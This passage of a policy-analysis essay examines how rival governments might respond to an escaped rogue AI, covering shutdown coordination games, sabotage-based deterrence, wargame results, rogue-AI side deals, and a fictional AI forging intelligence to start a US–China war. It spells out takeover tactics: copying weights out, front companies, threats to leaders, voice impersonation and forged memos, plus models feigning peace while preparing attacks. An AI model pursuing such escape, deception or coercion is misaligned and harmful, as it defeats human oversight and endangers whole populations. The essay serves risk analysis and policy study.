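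That result depends on a lone shutdown helping, which it would if the AI needed machines in both countries to remain dangerous, or if a partial shutdown slowed it enough for engineers to contain it. But if the AI can win using only the rival's machines, a government that shuts down alone suffers the disaster and has also disarmed itself, an outcome scored at −6 in the table.

The outcome then depends on where each government thinks the AI is. If each believes the dangerous copies are mainly on the other's machines, each expects to be safe and ahead if the rival alone shuts down, and still values that outcome at 6. The threshold returns to 0.5, the same as when the AI was much less dangerous. The greater danger makes neither government more willing to act, because each thinks its own shutdown would achieve little.

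If both governments instead accept that copies in either country could bring disaster, the value of holding out falls to 0 and the threshold drops to 0.2. Each government still needs some hope that its rival will act, but much less than before. Evidence of where the copies are running could therefore do more to encourage cooperation than further evidence of how dangerous they are.

### The argument that a race defeats itself

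In 2024 the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission, which reports to Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually meaning an AI about as capable as people at most mental work. Supporters of racing China to build superintelligence think the first country to succeed would gain a decisive military advantage, so the United States must get there first. Katzke and Futerman accept this premise for the sake of argument, and assume that governments are rational, well informed and chiefly concerned with survival. They conclude that these assumptions make racing a mistake.

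Their first reason is the risk of war. If a superintelligence could cancel out China's nuclear deterrent, Beijing would have grounds to attack American data centres before the American project succeeded. Washington could expect to avoid this only if Beijing did not understand the stakes, did not know how far the project had got, or thought it could win the race itself. But if Beijing did not understand the stakes, it would not be racing. Hiding a project of that size would be very hard. And if Beijing thought it could win, the race would be too close for Washington to spare any time for safety.

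They also argue that a system capable of defeating the armed forces of great powers would threaten its own country if it escaped control. The lead would be decisive only if the AI's abilities grew very fast, because other countries could keep up with slower growth. But methods of control are least likely to keep pace when growth is fast. The few people in charge of such a system could also use it to take over their own government, which would defeat the purpose of a race meant to protect democracy.

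Given these dangers, Katzke and Futerman think each country would rather hold back if the other did so. They call this a trust dilemma, also known as an assurance game. In their example, each country gets a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. A country that races alone gets 2, and its rival gets 0. By the same calculation as before, a country should hold back if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too. They therefore argue that verification could work even if it were far from perfect.

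The argument depends on giving racing alone that low value. A government that expected to win, keep control of the AI and remain a democracy might rate it above 10, which would make the game a prisoner's dilemma. RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* starts from such a dilemma. In its model, economic growth is highest when both countries cooperate, but they end up sabotaging each other. Adding powerful new weapons, repeated rounds or the option of striking first makes the competition worse.

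Which model is right depends more on what leaders believe about the danger than on the danger itself. In another RAND model of the race, leaders decide whether to speed up by weighing the perceived benefit of being first against perceived risks, including an uncontrolled AI. RAND describes this model as mathematically neutral between the two sides of the policy debate. Katzke and Futerman have a good reply to leaders who fear both a decisive Chinese advantage and loss of control, but it may not persuade those who fear only a Chinese advantage.

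Part of the argument for cooperating becomes stronger once an AI has escaped, because leaders no longer have to imagine a loss of control and nobody can use the escaped AI to dominate a rival. A country that holds out now gains only what it can get from keeping its other AI systems running.

The case for easy verification is much weaker for a shutdown, however. Katzke and Futerman cite research suggesting that arms control works best when inspectors can tell military uses of a technology from civilian ones, and when the technology is not yet woven into the economy and armed forces. Otherwise, inspectors have to see so much that they learn other military secrets. An unfinished superintelligence project could meet both conditions, since it would need enormous, recognisable data centres and nothing would yet depend on it. In a shutdown, though, inspectors would have to check ordinary AI in banks,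 factories and military bases. Katzke and Futerman think arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed.

They also expect trust to grow as each country sees the other keeping the agreement. But governments facing an AI that spreads within days would have to rely on the trust they already had. Switching off a system already in use is also riskier for a country than not building a new one, so the one-in-nine threshold probably understates how much trust a shutdown would need.

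### Restraint through threats of sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues put less weight on trust. They argue that rival governments will disable any project that looks likely to give one country control over the rest. Rivals have reason to do so because the project's owner could dominate them if it succeeds, and everyone is in danger if the owner loses control of the AI. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age.

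Sabotage could start with spying and secret tampering with training data or model weights, then escalate to open cyberattacks on cooling systems and power plants, and finally to missile strikes on data centres. The paper argues that defence is impractical, because an underground data centre could take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one and would still be open to hackers and disloyal staff. It concludes that the threat of sabotage already acts as a deterrent by default, and that it could postpone superintelligence without lengthy treaty negotiations.

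*Superintelligence Strategy* recommends steps to keep deterrence stable. Governments should tell each other in advance how they would escalate, so that nobody mistakes a limited cyberattack for the start of a war. They should build data centres away from cities and allow enough inspection to distinguish dangerous projects from everyday services. The paper also mentions a "joint off-switch" that both sides could use to disable projects.

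Oscar Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, breaks the proposal into three claims and gives his own probability for each. (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence.) Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, takes the United States as the leader. He puts a probability of about 70 per cent on China expecting to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone built a superintelligence. If so, he thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that Chinese sabotage would delay American development by at least six months. If that happened, he gives another 60 per cent to the United States backing down instead of risking a world war. Multiplied together, these give

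0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 0.25.

He sees about a one-in-four chance that threats and sabotage would restrain the United States in the way the proposal predicts. The figures are his personal judgements, and the result would change considerably if the claims were closely linked.

Delaney collects several writers' objections to each claim, without endorsing all of them. Even a superintelligence may be unable to disable every Chinese nuclear weapon, in which case Beijing would have less to fear. Beijing might also expect to catch up by copying or stealing American models. It would also have to consider how Washington would respond to an attack on American soil, particularly if data centres had become part of American military power.

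Another objection is that nobody can say exactly when a project becomes intolerable. A nuclear launch is a clear event, but an American company could add chips and enlarge its training runs gradually, and no single step would seem worth a war. Delaney answers that threats can work without a precise limit. Russian pilots do not know exactly what would lead a NATO country to shoot them down, and that uncertainty probably makes them more careful. A series of small attacks could also show Washington that Beijing was serious before either side did something worse.

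He adds that anyone who wants the standoff to work has a reason to keep data centres from becoming too secure, since rivals need to be able to watch and disrupt them. But weak security would also let spies steal model weights, leaving governments with more copies to find if the AI went rogue.

The proposal could also make attribution harder. Hendrycks and colleagues note that the results of training runs are hard to predict even when the software has no faults, so many cyberattacks could be mistaken for ordinary failures. Engineers who expected Chinese sabotage might just as easily make the opposite mistake and blame Beijing for strange behavior that came from the model itself.

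### Threats after an escape

Once an AI has escaped, deterrence has failed in its main purpose. Threatening to destroy a data centre can restrain the government or company that owns it, but is much less effective against an AI with copies elsewhere. The owner can also no longer comply by giving up the project.

Threats could still pressure a government that refuses to shut down. Suppose Beijing warns that it will disable any infected American data centre that stays on, and Washington makes a similar threat. In the shutdown game with its starting values, these threats might lower the value of holding out from 6 to 3. Each government would then shut down if it put the chance of its rival doing so above about 29 per cent, rather than 50 per cent.

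But governments exchanging threats also have more reason to fear being defenceless. A military commander who expected an attack on data centres would be especially reluctant to switch off AI-assisted air defences. If that fear lowered the value of shutting down alone from 0 to −2, the threshold would rise back to about 44 per cent, and most of the benefit would disappear.

The technical preparations for sabotage might be more useful than the threats. A government that has studied how to disable its rival's data centres could do so at the rival's request if local engineers had lost access to them. Disabling them without permission would be an attack on a nuclear power in the middle of a crisis. A joint off-switch would also work, if the rogue AI could not disable it or use it against either country.

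### How players behaved in simulated races

No two governments have yet faced this choice, but a tabletop game called Intelligence Rising offers some evidence of how people might behave. Its players act as the United States, China and leading technology companies. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 games played from September 2020 to July 2024, totalling almost 200 hours.

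The game usually has four teams, two representing governments and two representing companies. Each turn, the teams commit to how they will use their research capacity and which policies they will pursue, before learning what the others have done. They can keep some of these decisions secret. A facilitator then works out the consequences. If a team completes a "radically transformative AI", the most advanced kind in the game, a dice roll determines whether it is safe.

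In quite a few games, the side that was behind attacked the leader to stop it from finishing. Companies tended to side with their own governments, so commercial competition became competition between two national blocs. The facilitators say running the game has made them considerably more worried about direct military conflict over AI.

Players often tried to negotiate near the end of the game, but agreements made under time pressure usually failed to satisfy both governments. Sometimes a team broke a hurried agreement, and the game ended in cyberattacks or military conflict. Deception was common throughout. In one of the paper's examples, a company signs a treaty against advancing AI before the safety research is complete, then does the forbidden research in secret.

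The best results came when players recognised the danger early, built trust over several years of game time and agreed on strong verification. This fits the shutdown game, where the outcome depends on what each side already expects of the other. Even then, a dice roll usually determined whether the finished AI was safe.

These results call for some caution because the three facilitators whose recollections form the evidence also helped design the game, judged the players' actions and wrote the paper. They had completed written records for only 17 of the 43 games. Nearly half of the games took place in Britain, and the players came largely from groups already interested in AI and its risks. Some findings also follow from the rules. For example, governments in the game often struggled to keep up with companies, which is unsurprising because the designers made companies pull ahead unless governments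 acted early.

The players also knew the game would soon end. A real president would have to live with the consequences of breaking an agreement and might be more careful, but one who feared permanent defeat might also be less willing to give way than someone playing for an afternoon.

RAND's exercises are closer to an actual government decision, because players advise an American president. In Cyber Surprise, which RAND ran six times, players facing a Chinese lead in AI favoured an aggressive response. In Two Moonshots, which it also ran six times, players who saw an advantage in moving first wanted a more aggressive response. This fits the shutdown game, where a larger gain from acting alone makes cooperation harder to sustain.

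In the Robot Insurgency exercise, by contrast, players wanted to work with Beijing if a rogue AI was responsible. The scenarios differ in too many ways for a strict comparison, but they suggest that American officials may become much more willing to cooperate once the AI is the enemy, provided they do not also think China is about to gain a decisive lead. An AI is perhaps most likely to escape when two countries are racing to build one, so officials could easily face both problems at once.

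## Would a government accept a rogue AI's help against its rival?

In the shutdown game, each government thinks only about what the other will do. A rogue AI that can communicate might also bargain with one of them. It needs servers, electricity, factories and officials who will leave it alone, and a government can provide all of these. In return, the AI could offer to help a government get ahead in an arms race it fears losing.

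### What the AI could offer

Shulman argued to Patel that if the great powers distrust each other so much that they neglect safety and an AI escapes, the states that are behind in AI will probably also give a great deal for the newest systems. If the United States and its allies were ahead, he said, the AI could copy its weights out of their data centres and contact the leaders of an isolated country such as North Korea, or of Russia or China. It would ask for infrastructure and workers to build robots or server farms under its own control, and in return the country would get technology to help it catch up.

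Shulman accepts that a government and a rogue AI would have trouble trusting each other, but the government could check some of the benefits the AI offered immediately. For example, he expects advanced AI to be good at finding hidden missile submarines in sensor data, and a navy could test such software on its own submarines before relying on it.

If the government hesitates, the AI can point out that the leading powers will keep advancing and that some other government or organisation may take the deal. The AI can also make threats. Shulman thinks that an AI able to kill most of a country's people would negotiate from a position like a nuclear power's. It could threaten leaders personally too, since hacking might reveal their locations and stolen money could pay for an assassin.

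The AI would not need many partners. Shulman points out that the more it can strengthen an ally's armed forces, the fewer allies it needs, and that such an ally might soon be too dangerous for anyone to attack. If either the US or China accepted the AI's help, the other would probably have to choose between tolerating the AI and going to war.

### Would any government be so foolish?

Patel wondered what government would be stupid enough to help an AI build robot armies, and hoped that even China or Russia would refuse this "faustian bargain". He had earlier asked whether a government would rather lose most of its population than all its power, when the AI was obviously aiming at a takeover. Shulman replied that leaders would be choosing under uncertainty. Resisting might mean certain death now, while giving in would leave some chance that they could catch up later or that the AI's promises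 were true.

Shulman also thought the AI would have plenty of arguments. It could say that it had never elected the officials it was supposed to obey, that it had nothing against humanity, and that it would treat whoever helped it better than everyone else. He finds that last promise "not totally unbelievable", and an AI with vast resources could indeed keep one country comfortable with a small share of them. But an AI that meant to break the promise would make it too, so the promise should do little to change a government's mind.

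Shulman puts more weight on the AI's skill. It might negotiate far better than any human and know its counterparts' secrets. Patel gives the example of Lyndon Johnson, who for decades convinced racist southern politicians that he was on their side, then as president did the opposite of what they had expected. But those politicians thought they knew Johnson and had seen years of apparent loyalty from him, while a rogue AI would be known from the start to have escaped from its developers.

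The AI would also have to prove that it could deliver what it promised. A commenter on a fictional deal published on the blog of the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, pointed out that the AIs in the story had to demonstrate their power while hiding the weapons they were making. A real AI would have a similar problem, because the more it showed a government, the more evidence of the danger that government would have and could share with its rival.

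Most of these replies depend on a government trusting or fearing the AI. The exception is the reply that someone else may accept the AI's help, because a government could think the AI was probably lying and still worry about what its rival would gain if it was telling the truth.

### Help given unknowingly

Patel suggested that the AI could get round his own objection by posing as a human group, such as the Yakuza, Japan's organised crime syndicates. It could say it wanted a server farm because Amazon would not rent it one. Officials might then help without knowing they were dealing with an AI.

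A government might accept a rogue AI's help without realizing it came from an AI, because spies are used to dealing with people who hide their identities. If an unknown broker offered a Chinese intelligence agency stolen American model designs in exchange for computing time, the agency might see an ordinary opportunity for espionage. American officials could make the same mistake about a supposed defector from a Chinese laboratory. The hackers in the GTG-1002 campaign got Claude to help by posing as employees of a security firm, and an AI could deceive people in a similar way.

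The disguise would probably work best for small requests. A front company could rent a few hundred chips without attracting much attention, but a robot factory would need permits, large amounts of electricity and months of contact with officials, some of whom would want to meet the owners. A rogue AI might therefore start with a small deal through a front company and reveal itself later, if at all.

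Officials who discovered the truth might lose the flow of technology if they shut down the servers, and warning the rival would mean admitting that they had bought stolen secrets and sheltered the AI. They would have some of the same reasons to stay silent as a government whose own AI had escaped.

### When rewards divide opponents

States have long tried to divide their opponents in similar ways. In *Preventing Enemy Coalitions*, the political scientist Timothy Crawford (2011) argues that wedge strategies are most likely to have significant effects when they use selective accommodation, which means offering concessions or other rewards to one opponent to detach it from the rest. An expansionist state can use such rewards to persuade others to leave the fighting to someone else, join the stronger side, or keep out of sight.

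One of Crawford's cases is Germany's approach to the Soviet Union in 1939. Britain and France were trying to bring the Soviet Union into an alliance against Hitler. Germany could offer Stalin a free hand in eastern Poland and much of the Baltic region, which Britain and France would not. Germany and the Soviet Union signed their pact in August, and Soviet troops entered Poland less than a month later. Stalin got much of the territory quickly, but Hitler kept his promise not to attack only until June 1941.

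Crawford later set out questions for a government considering a wedge strategy, according to *Countering Chinese and Russian Alliance Wedge Strategies* (Lee, 2022), a summary of a panel held by the American research organisation CNA. The government would ask how much difference a change in the target's position would make, whether it could outbid its adversary on what the target wants most and deliver soon enough without anyone else's help, and whether it would be enough for the target to stay neutral.

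These questions suggest that China would be an attractive target for an AI trained in the United States. China has a large industrial base and many data centres that Washington could reach only by hacking or force. The AI could also offer China more technology than Washington, which would give up its lead if it matched the offer. The AI could send software or designs within hours. But if Beijing cared most about preventing any outside power from controlling China, Washington could make a better offer just by agreeing to help destroy the AI.

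Neutrality is the most worrying of these possibilities because it asks so little of a government. Patel's objection concerns a government that helps an AI build robot armies, which is about the largest favour an AI could request. The AI might instead ask Beijing to delay a shutdown by a week, or not to inspect one group of servers too closely. Officials could convince themselves that they had promised almost nothing, even though a week might give the AI enough time to spread.

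### When threats divide opponents

Coercion has a worse record. Lee reports that CNA analysts studied six recent Chinese and Russian attempts to weaken ties between the United States and its allies. They found only one clear success, in which Russia used arms sales to divide Turkey from the rest of NATO. China and Russia seemed to prefer rewards but often turned to pressure when rewards failed. Pressure sometimes drove the target closer to Washington, as China's pressure on Australia did.

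Yasuhiro Izumikawa accepts that states usually prefer to offer rewards, but thinks history contains too many cases of coercion to ignore. In his theory, states turn to coercion when they see the target's ties with their adversary as a grave threat. States can also combine the two methods. At the panel Lee summarised, CNA analyst Andrew Taffer said the United States had divided China from the Soviet Union during the Cold War by first applying pressure and then offering rewards.

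A rogue AI facing imminent shutdown would have a strong reason to use threats. Threatening both countries would help each believe that the other was also a victim, so the AI could do better by threatening only one and offering the other protection. Still, these precedents involve trade restrictions, military pressure and political interference. No state in them faced a credible threat to kill most of its citizens, so they are poor evidence of how a government would respond to one.

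### Promises from a stronger partner

Even an attractive offer may fail because of a commitment problem, in which one party will later have the power and the motive to break the bargain. The philosopher Simon Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, examines this problem using a standard model of war. An AI and humans divide resources worth 1. A war destroys a fraction *d* of the resources, and the winner takes the rest. If the AI wins with probability *p*, its expected payoff from war is *p*(1 − *d*), and the humans' is (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*).

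Suppose each side has an even chance of winning a war that would destroy a fifth of the resources. Each expects 0.4 from fighting, so both would do better with any division that gives the AI between 0.4 and 0.6. But if they agree to an even split and the AI's chance of winning then rises to 0.9, the AI can expect 0.72 from a war and insist on at least that much. The humans would then get at most 0.28, for a total of no more than 0.78 over the two periods. They could expect 0.8 by fighting at the start for control in both periods. The AI's promise to keep the split even would avoid the war if the humans believed it, but they have no reason to.

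Goldstein expects AI capabilities to grow with more data and computing power, sometimes suddenly, and perhaps faster if AIs improve themselves. Gradual changes leave more room for bargaining than sudden ones. He also describes a worse case, in which the bargain itself shifts power, as when two countries negotiate over territory that will strengthen whichever gets it. His AI examples are negotiations over whether an AI may improve itself and whether it will accept an off-switch. A deal that gave the AI servers or factories would also shift power, because the state would be giving the AI the means to break their agreement in return for its help.

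The AI would also have no guarantee that the state would keep its side of the deal, because officials could switch off the servers once they had the technology. The two sides might therefore trade in instalments, with each providing a little before the other provided more, but this would work only while both could still withdraw.

Suppose each instalment gives the state technology worth 5 but carries a risk that the AI will become too strong to switch off, which would be a loss of 100. The risk is 1 per cent in the first instalment and rises by one percentage point each time. The first four instalments are worth taking, the fifth breaks even, and later ones are not worth taking. The total chance of having lost control is about 14 per cent after five instalments and about 43 per cent after ten. Officials who could measure the growing risk would stop in time, but Goldstein thinks AI capabilities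 are unusually hard to measure, and ten smooth exchanges could easily make the officials more confident even as the risk grew.

Safeguards might reduce this risk. Goldstein recommends limiting the growth of AI capabilities and preventing AIs from improving other AIs. A government could insist on both and keep the ability to shut the AI down. An AI that accepted these terms would give up much of what it wanted from the deal. If it only pretended to accept them, the government would wrongly feel safe. Goldstein expects people to overestimate their chances against AI, so the officials most willing to bargain might also have the least reason to trust their safeguards.

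The paper concerns peace between humanity and AIs of roughly human-level power. Goldstein says his kind of model does not apply when one side is dramatically stronger. But his analysis supports Patel if it is applied to a side deal, because a government that looked far enough ahead would see that the AI's promise was worth little. The remaining danger is that the government might accept the deal anyway, because it was more afraid of its rival accepting one.

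### Accepting because the rival might

This fear can make a government accept a deal it would otherwise reject. In this invented example, the deal brings a government 20 if the AI keeps its word and −100 if it does not. The government gives each outcome a probability of one half, so the deal has an expected value of

0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × (−100) = −40.

If the government refuses and nobody else accepts, it gets 0. If its rival accepts instead, it loses 60 because the rival gains a large advantage. Let *r* be the probability that the rival accepts after the government has refused. Refusing is then worth −60*r*, and accepting is better when

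−40 > −60*r*, or *r* > 2/3.

At an *r* of 0.7, the government expects to lose 42 by refusing and 40 by accepting, so it accepts even though it expects the deal to do harm. Its rival may reason the same way. If so, whichever government the AI contacts first will accept, although both would be better off if neither did.

The decision depends heavily on how far the government trusts the AI. If it thinks the AI has an 80 per cent chance of keeping its word, the deal's value rises to −4, and the government should accept if it sees even a 7 per cent chance that its rival will. If it puts the AI's chance of keeping its word at one third or less, it should refuse even if it is certain that the rival will accept. An AI that cannot convince a government that it is honest might therefore still get a deal by persuading the government that it has at least an even chance of keeping its word.

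The next table keeps the even odds and changes the cost of refusing.

| Situation | Value of accepting | Value of refusing | Accept if *r* is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values | −40 | −60*r* | above two thirds |
| The government will lose 30 even if nobody accepts | −40 | −30 − 30*r* | above one third |
| The rival's deal would ruin both states, but accepting first prevents it | −40 | −100*r* | above 0.4 |
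| The rival's deal would ruin both states, and accepting first does not prevent it | −40 − 60*r* | −100*r* | never high enough |

The second row describes a government that is falling behind, as in Shulman's argument. It has less to lose by taking a risk, so it would accept the AI's help even if it feared its rival less. A government with a comfortable lead would be closer to the starting values.

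A government may be more willing to accept the AI's help if it expects a deal between the AI and its rival to end in disaster for both countries, even though that danger seems like a reason for each to refuse. The threshold for accepting falls from two thirds to 0.4 if the government thinks that accepting first would keep the AI away from its rival. Officials might persuade themselves that the AI was safer in their hands. They lose that excuse in the last row, where the rival can make its own deal anyway. Accepting then does nothing to prevent the disaster and adds another way for it to happen.

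The last row seems more realistic for an AI that can copy itself. It could work for both governments at once, and a promise to work for only one would be as hard to enforce as any other promise it made. Officials who understood this would have much less reason to try to accept its help before their rival did. Evidence that the AI had approached both governments would help convince them.

A mutual pledge to refuse would work by lowering *r*. With the starting values, if Washington believed Beijing's pledge enough to put *r* at 0.1, it would lose only 6 by refusing. Even partial belief would help, since any *r* below two thirds is low enough to make refusing the better choice.

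### Lenin's journey through Germany

In the spring of 1917, Germany was fighting Russia in the east and Britain and France in the west, and the United States had just joined its enemies. Lenin, the leader of the Bolshevik revolutionaries, was living in exile in Switzerland and wanted Russia to leave the war. On 9 April, he and about 30 companions left Zurich by train after the German government agreed to let them cross Germany. They reached the Russian capital a week later. German officials also sent the Bolsheviks money, though historians disagree about how much difference it made.

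Germany got what it wanted. The Bolsheviks seized power in November, agreed to an armistice in December and, the following March, signed a peace treaty that gave up huge territories. Germany moved dozens of divisions to the western front.

The benefits did not last. Soviet diplomats in Berlin gave money to German revolutionaries, and the German government expelled the diplomats in early November 1918. A few days later, revolution forced out the Kaiser, Germany lost the war, and the Bolsheviks cancelled the treaty. General Erich Ludendorff, who had helped direct the German war effort, wrote in his memoirs that Lenin's journey made military sense, but that the government should have made sure Germany did not fall along with Russia.

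This case weakens Patel's hope that governments would avoid such bargains. The Kaiser's officials knew that Lenin wanted to overthrow monarchies, including theirs, but helped him anyway because the war seemed more urgent. They also avoided much of the commitment problem. Lenin already wanted Russia out of the war, so they could expect the main benefit without relying on his gratitude. Similarly, Beijing might leave a rogue AI alone without making a deal with it, if it expected the AI to keep attacking American networks for its own reasons.

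But Lenin was much less dangerous to Germany than a rogue AI would be to its host. He went to Russia, where he had followers but no army, and when his government later stalled in the peace talks, German troops advanced until it signed. An AI would be running inside its host's data centres and might soon be too strong to coerce. The case shows that a desperate government will help a declared enemy of its own system when it expects the damage to fall mostly on someone else. It does not show that helping Lenin ruined Germany, which was defeated mainly by the armies in the west.

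### The allies of Cortés

The people of Tlaxcala are the most useful example of the local allies in Shulman's comparison with the Spanish conquest of Mexico. They had kept their independence from the Aztecs, who surrounded them and cut off supplies such as salt and cotton. They fought Hernán Cortés when he arrived in 1519, then made peace and joined him.

In the summer of 1520, the Aztecs drove the Spaniards out of the Aztec capital, inflicting heavy losses. According to Spanish accounts, Aztec envoys then asked Tlaxcala to join them against the invaders. Tlaxcala's leaders argued about it and refused, and the next year their soldiers helped Cortés take the city. The two peoples could have joined forces while the Spaniards were weak, but the old enmity between them helped to prevent it.

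Shulman told Patel that the Spaniards gradually subjugated all their allies after the conquest. This happened slowly to Tlaxcala because the Spanish crown granted it privileges other communities lacked, including some self-government. Tlaxcala's example might not greatly discourage a government that cares mainly about the next ten years.

The comparison is less alarming for two reasons. Tlaxcala's leaders could not know how many Spaniards lived across the ocean or would follow, whereas today's leaders have heard years of warnings about AI takeover, though they may not believe them. Smallpox also killed a large part of the population from 1520 onwards and weakened the Aztecs' defence, so alliances alone do not explain their defeat.

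Matt Gardiner, in *The Aztec Empire*, points out that Spanish writers presented the conquest as a just war, and they had reason to portray their allies as willing partners. *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*, a blog post that applies the conquests to AI, warns that its writer is not a historian and that the cases prove nothing about AI. Patel added the example of the British East India Company, which allied with some Indian kingdoms against others. All these outsiders succeeded. Judging how often such offers work would also require studying outsiders whom local rulers refused or joined forces to defeat.

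### Who would lose power?

The examples so far treat each government as a single decision-maker. Goldstein sets aside the motives of particular leaders because they are hard to predict. But those motives matter here, because a deal might benefit a country for a time while leaving its leaders with nothing.

China's leaders would have strong reasons to refuse a rogue AI's help. The Communist Party does not allow other organisations to compete with it for power, and an AI with its own factories and server farms would be a far more serious competitor than any it has suppressed. The party also controls the courts, the press and the armed forces, so it would have more to lose than a government that expects to leave office. This supports Patel's hope that even China would say no.

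An American president would also lose authority to the AI, and probably could not keep a deal secret for long, because too many officials, company engineers and members of Congress would have to cooperate or fail to notice. However, a president normally leaves office after at most eight years, and might care more about an immediate defeat than about a danger that would fall on a successor.

These motives could reverse in a crisis. Suppose a leader expects to be overthrown after losing a war, and rates refusal at −90 whatever the rival does. At the even odds used earlier, accepting the AI's offer is worth −40. The leader will accept, even though the country as a whole might do better by surrendering to its human enemy. The personal threats Shulman described would work similarly, by making refusal disastrous for the person deciding.

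A deal with a rogue AI might not need a leader's approval. A general, a company or an intelligence agency could make one and keep it from the rest of the government. Larger favours would be harder to hide, but leaders might never hear of a request for a short delay or a few servers.

Other countries may be more tempted than either great power. In *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026) argue that fragile states in long wars might use AI to replace officials and officers they lack, giving a misaligned system more information and power. They call this the most speculative part of their work, and it depends on such states getting highly capable AI. It also concerns AI that a government has chosen to use, which is easier to imagine than a government bargaining with an AI it knows is rogue. But many governments might be tempted. Kempkey and colleagues cite a count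 of 61 active conflicts involving states in 2024, the most in data going back to 1946.

Washington and Beijing could put heavy pressure on a small country that sheltered a rogue AI if they agreed to, but they might disagree if the country was a partner of one of them. For example, Beijing might resist American strikes on a server farm in North Korea even if it wanted the AI gone.

### An untested offer

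No published exercise appears to have tested how the two governments would answer such an offer. The AI agents in RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise made no offers, and the usual teams in Intelligence Rising do not include a rogue AI.

The *AI 2027* team runs simulations that could provide a better test, because one player plays the AI. In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, Steven Adler describes playing the AI in a game where each 30-minute round represented a few months and the AI became more capable over time. An organiser could have the AI player send private offers to the American and Chinese teams and see whether either team told the other. But Adler acknowledges that his plans were probably worse than a real superintelligence's would be, so players who refused an offer from him might have found a better negotiator harder to turn down.

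## Could an AI provoke the rivals into fighting, or settle terms behind their backs?

An AI could exploit the rivalry even if neither government would make a side deal with it. It could forge evidence that led each country to attack the other. Or, if both countries relied on AI advisers, the advisers could make a deal with each other and present it to the humans as peace.

Stories that show an AI provoking rivals into fighting, or settling terms behind their backs, from start to finish are fiction. Experiments with language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, offer evidence on a few of the steps.

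### A war started by forgeries

In Clymer's story, a rogue model called U3 is preparing to release biological weapons. It expects to win even if the surviving armed forces fight back, but as an extra precaution it starts a war between the United States and China to use up many of the missiles that could destroy its factories.

U3 has already hacked government communications in both countries. It sends an assistant in the Chinese leadership's compound a message saying that a senior official needs a memo on an invasion of Taiwan planned for three months' time. The assistant prepares the memo and leaves it in an office, where a CIA informant collects it. The invasion plan is false, but the memo does come from the compound, so checking its origin would not expose the trick. U3 adds hints through hacked messaging apps and blackmailed aides, and within weeks the CIA is confident that China will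 invade.

Meanwhile, U3 tells Beijing that the United States is planning to attack China's AI supply chains. Chinese leaders find this believable because Washington has been sending more forces to the Pacific and making more munitions. U3 then calls an American warship near Taiwan, imitates a commander's voice, reads out valid authentication codes and orders a strike on a Chinese base. The American president is surprised by the strike but does not want to admit a mistake and thinks war is coming anyway. Congress authorises force, and within two weeks both countries have fired most of their long-range conventional missiles.

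| Step | What must be true | What could stop it |
|---|---|---|
| The CIA expects an invasion | U3 controls several channels the CIA trusts | A source U3 has not reached, such as satellite pictures of Chinese ports |
| Beijing expects an American strike | Chinese leaders already think Washington might do it | A denial from Washington that Beijing believes |
| The warship attacks | U3 has the codes, and one officer can approve the strike | A call back to headquarters on a separate line |
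| Washington stands by the attack | The president fears embarrassment more than war | A quick admission that the order was false |
| Beijing retaliates in force | Chinese leaders think the expected attack has begun | Enough time to hear an explanation |

Two countries that already expected war would meet several of these conditions. The last two steps require no new forgery. The president could still have told Beijing the truth after the strike, and the war happens partly because he prefers to defend his mistake rather than admit it.

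Clymer also limits what the AI can achieve. U3 hopes for a nuclear war, but that looks increasingly unlikely as national security officials become suspicious of how the fighting began. After U3 releases its diseases, Washington and Beijing sign an emergency treaty against the pandemic and whoever might be behind it, but by then they have used up many of their weapons.

### Could independent evidence expose the forgery?

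Independent sources are the best protection against this sort of deception, provided that they really are independent. Suppose the CIA starts with a 10 per cent estimate that China will invade within three months. It then receives four reports, each three times likelier to appear if the plan is real. If the reports are independent, the odds rise from 1 to 9 against an invasion to

(1 ÷ 9) × 3⁴ = 9,

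or a probability of 90 per cent. If all four come from the same forger, they should count as only one report, and the probability should rise to just 25 per cent. An analyst who failed to notice the common source would be far too confident.

Suppose the analyst makes this mistake, but satellites then find no invasion fleet in Chinese ports, a result 20 times more likely if there is no plan to invade than if there is one. The odds of a plan fall from 9 to 0.45, and the probability from 90 per cent to about 31 per cent. Invading Taiwan would take a great many ships and troops, so a lie about an invasion is hard to sustain when a government looks for them. A lie about a secret missile strike would be harder to disprove, because the strike would need far fewer visible preparations.

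The check has to come early, though. If Washington responds to a forged memo by sending ships to the Pacific, Chinese satellites will see real ships. Beijing may then move its own forces, which will seem to confirm the memo. After a few weeks of this, even honest and independent sources will report that both countries are preparing for war.

Washington and Beijing could also compare the warnings they had received. In Clymer's story, each is warned at about the same time that the other is planning an attack, and each knows that it is not planning one itself. But the CIA would have to reveal that it had an informant in the Chinese leadership's compound, and a denial by the accused government would prove little, as in cases of mistaken attribution.

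An AI whose forgery fails can try again unless someone catches it. For illustration, give each attempt a 20 per cent chance of starting a war, a 30 per cent chance of exposing the AI and a 50 per cent chance of achieving nothing. If the AI keeps trying, the chance that war comes before exposure is

0.2 ÷ (0.2 + 0.3) = 0.4.

Doubling the chance of exposure to 60 per cent would lower this to 25 per cent, the same effect as halving the chance that an attempt succeeds. Governments should therefore investigate even forgeries that did no harm, and they would have to tell each other what they found. If Washington discovered the false memo and kept quiet to protect its informant, U3 could go on deceiving Beijing.

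### What AI advisers recommend in a crisis

Officials with only minutes to judge such evidence might ask an AI what to do. Several experiments suggest that its advice could make matters worse, even if the AI was not plotting anything.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three language models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games, totalling 329 turns. In each turn, both leaders simultaneously chose a public signal and a private action that could differ from it. The models sometimes signalled peaceful intentions while preparing to attack. Threats led to counter-escalation more often than to compliance. The models sometimes reduced the level of violence, but none ever made a concession or withdrew. Full-scale nuclear attacks were rare but did happen.

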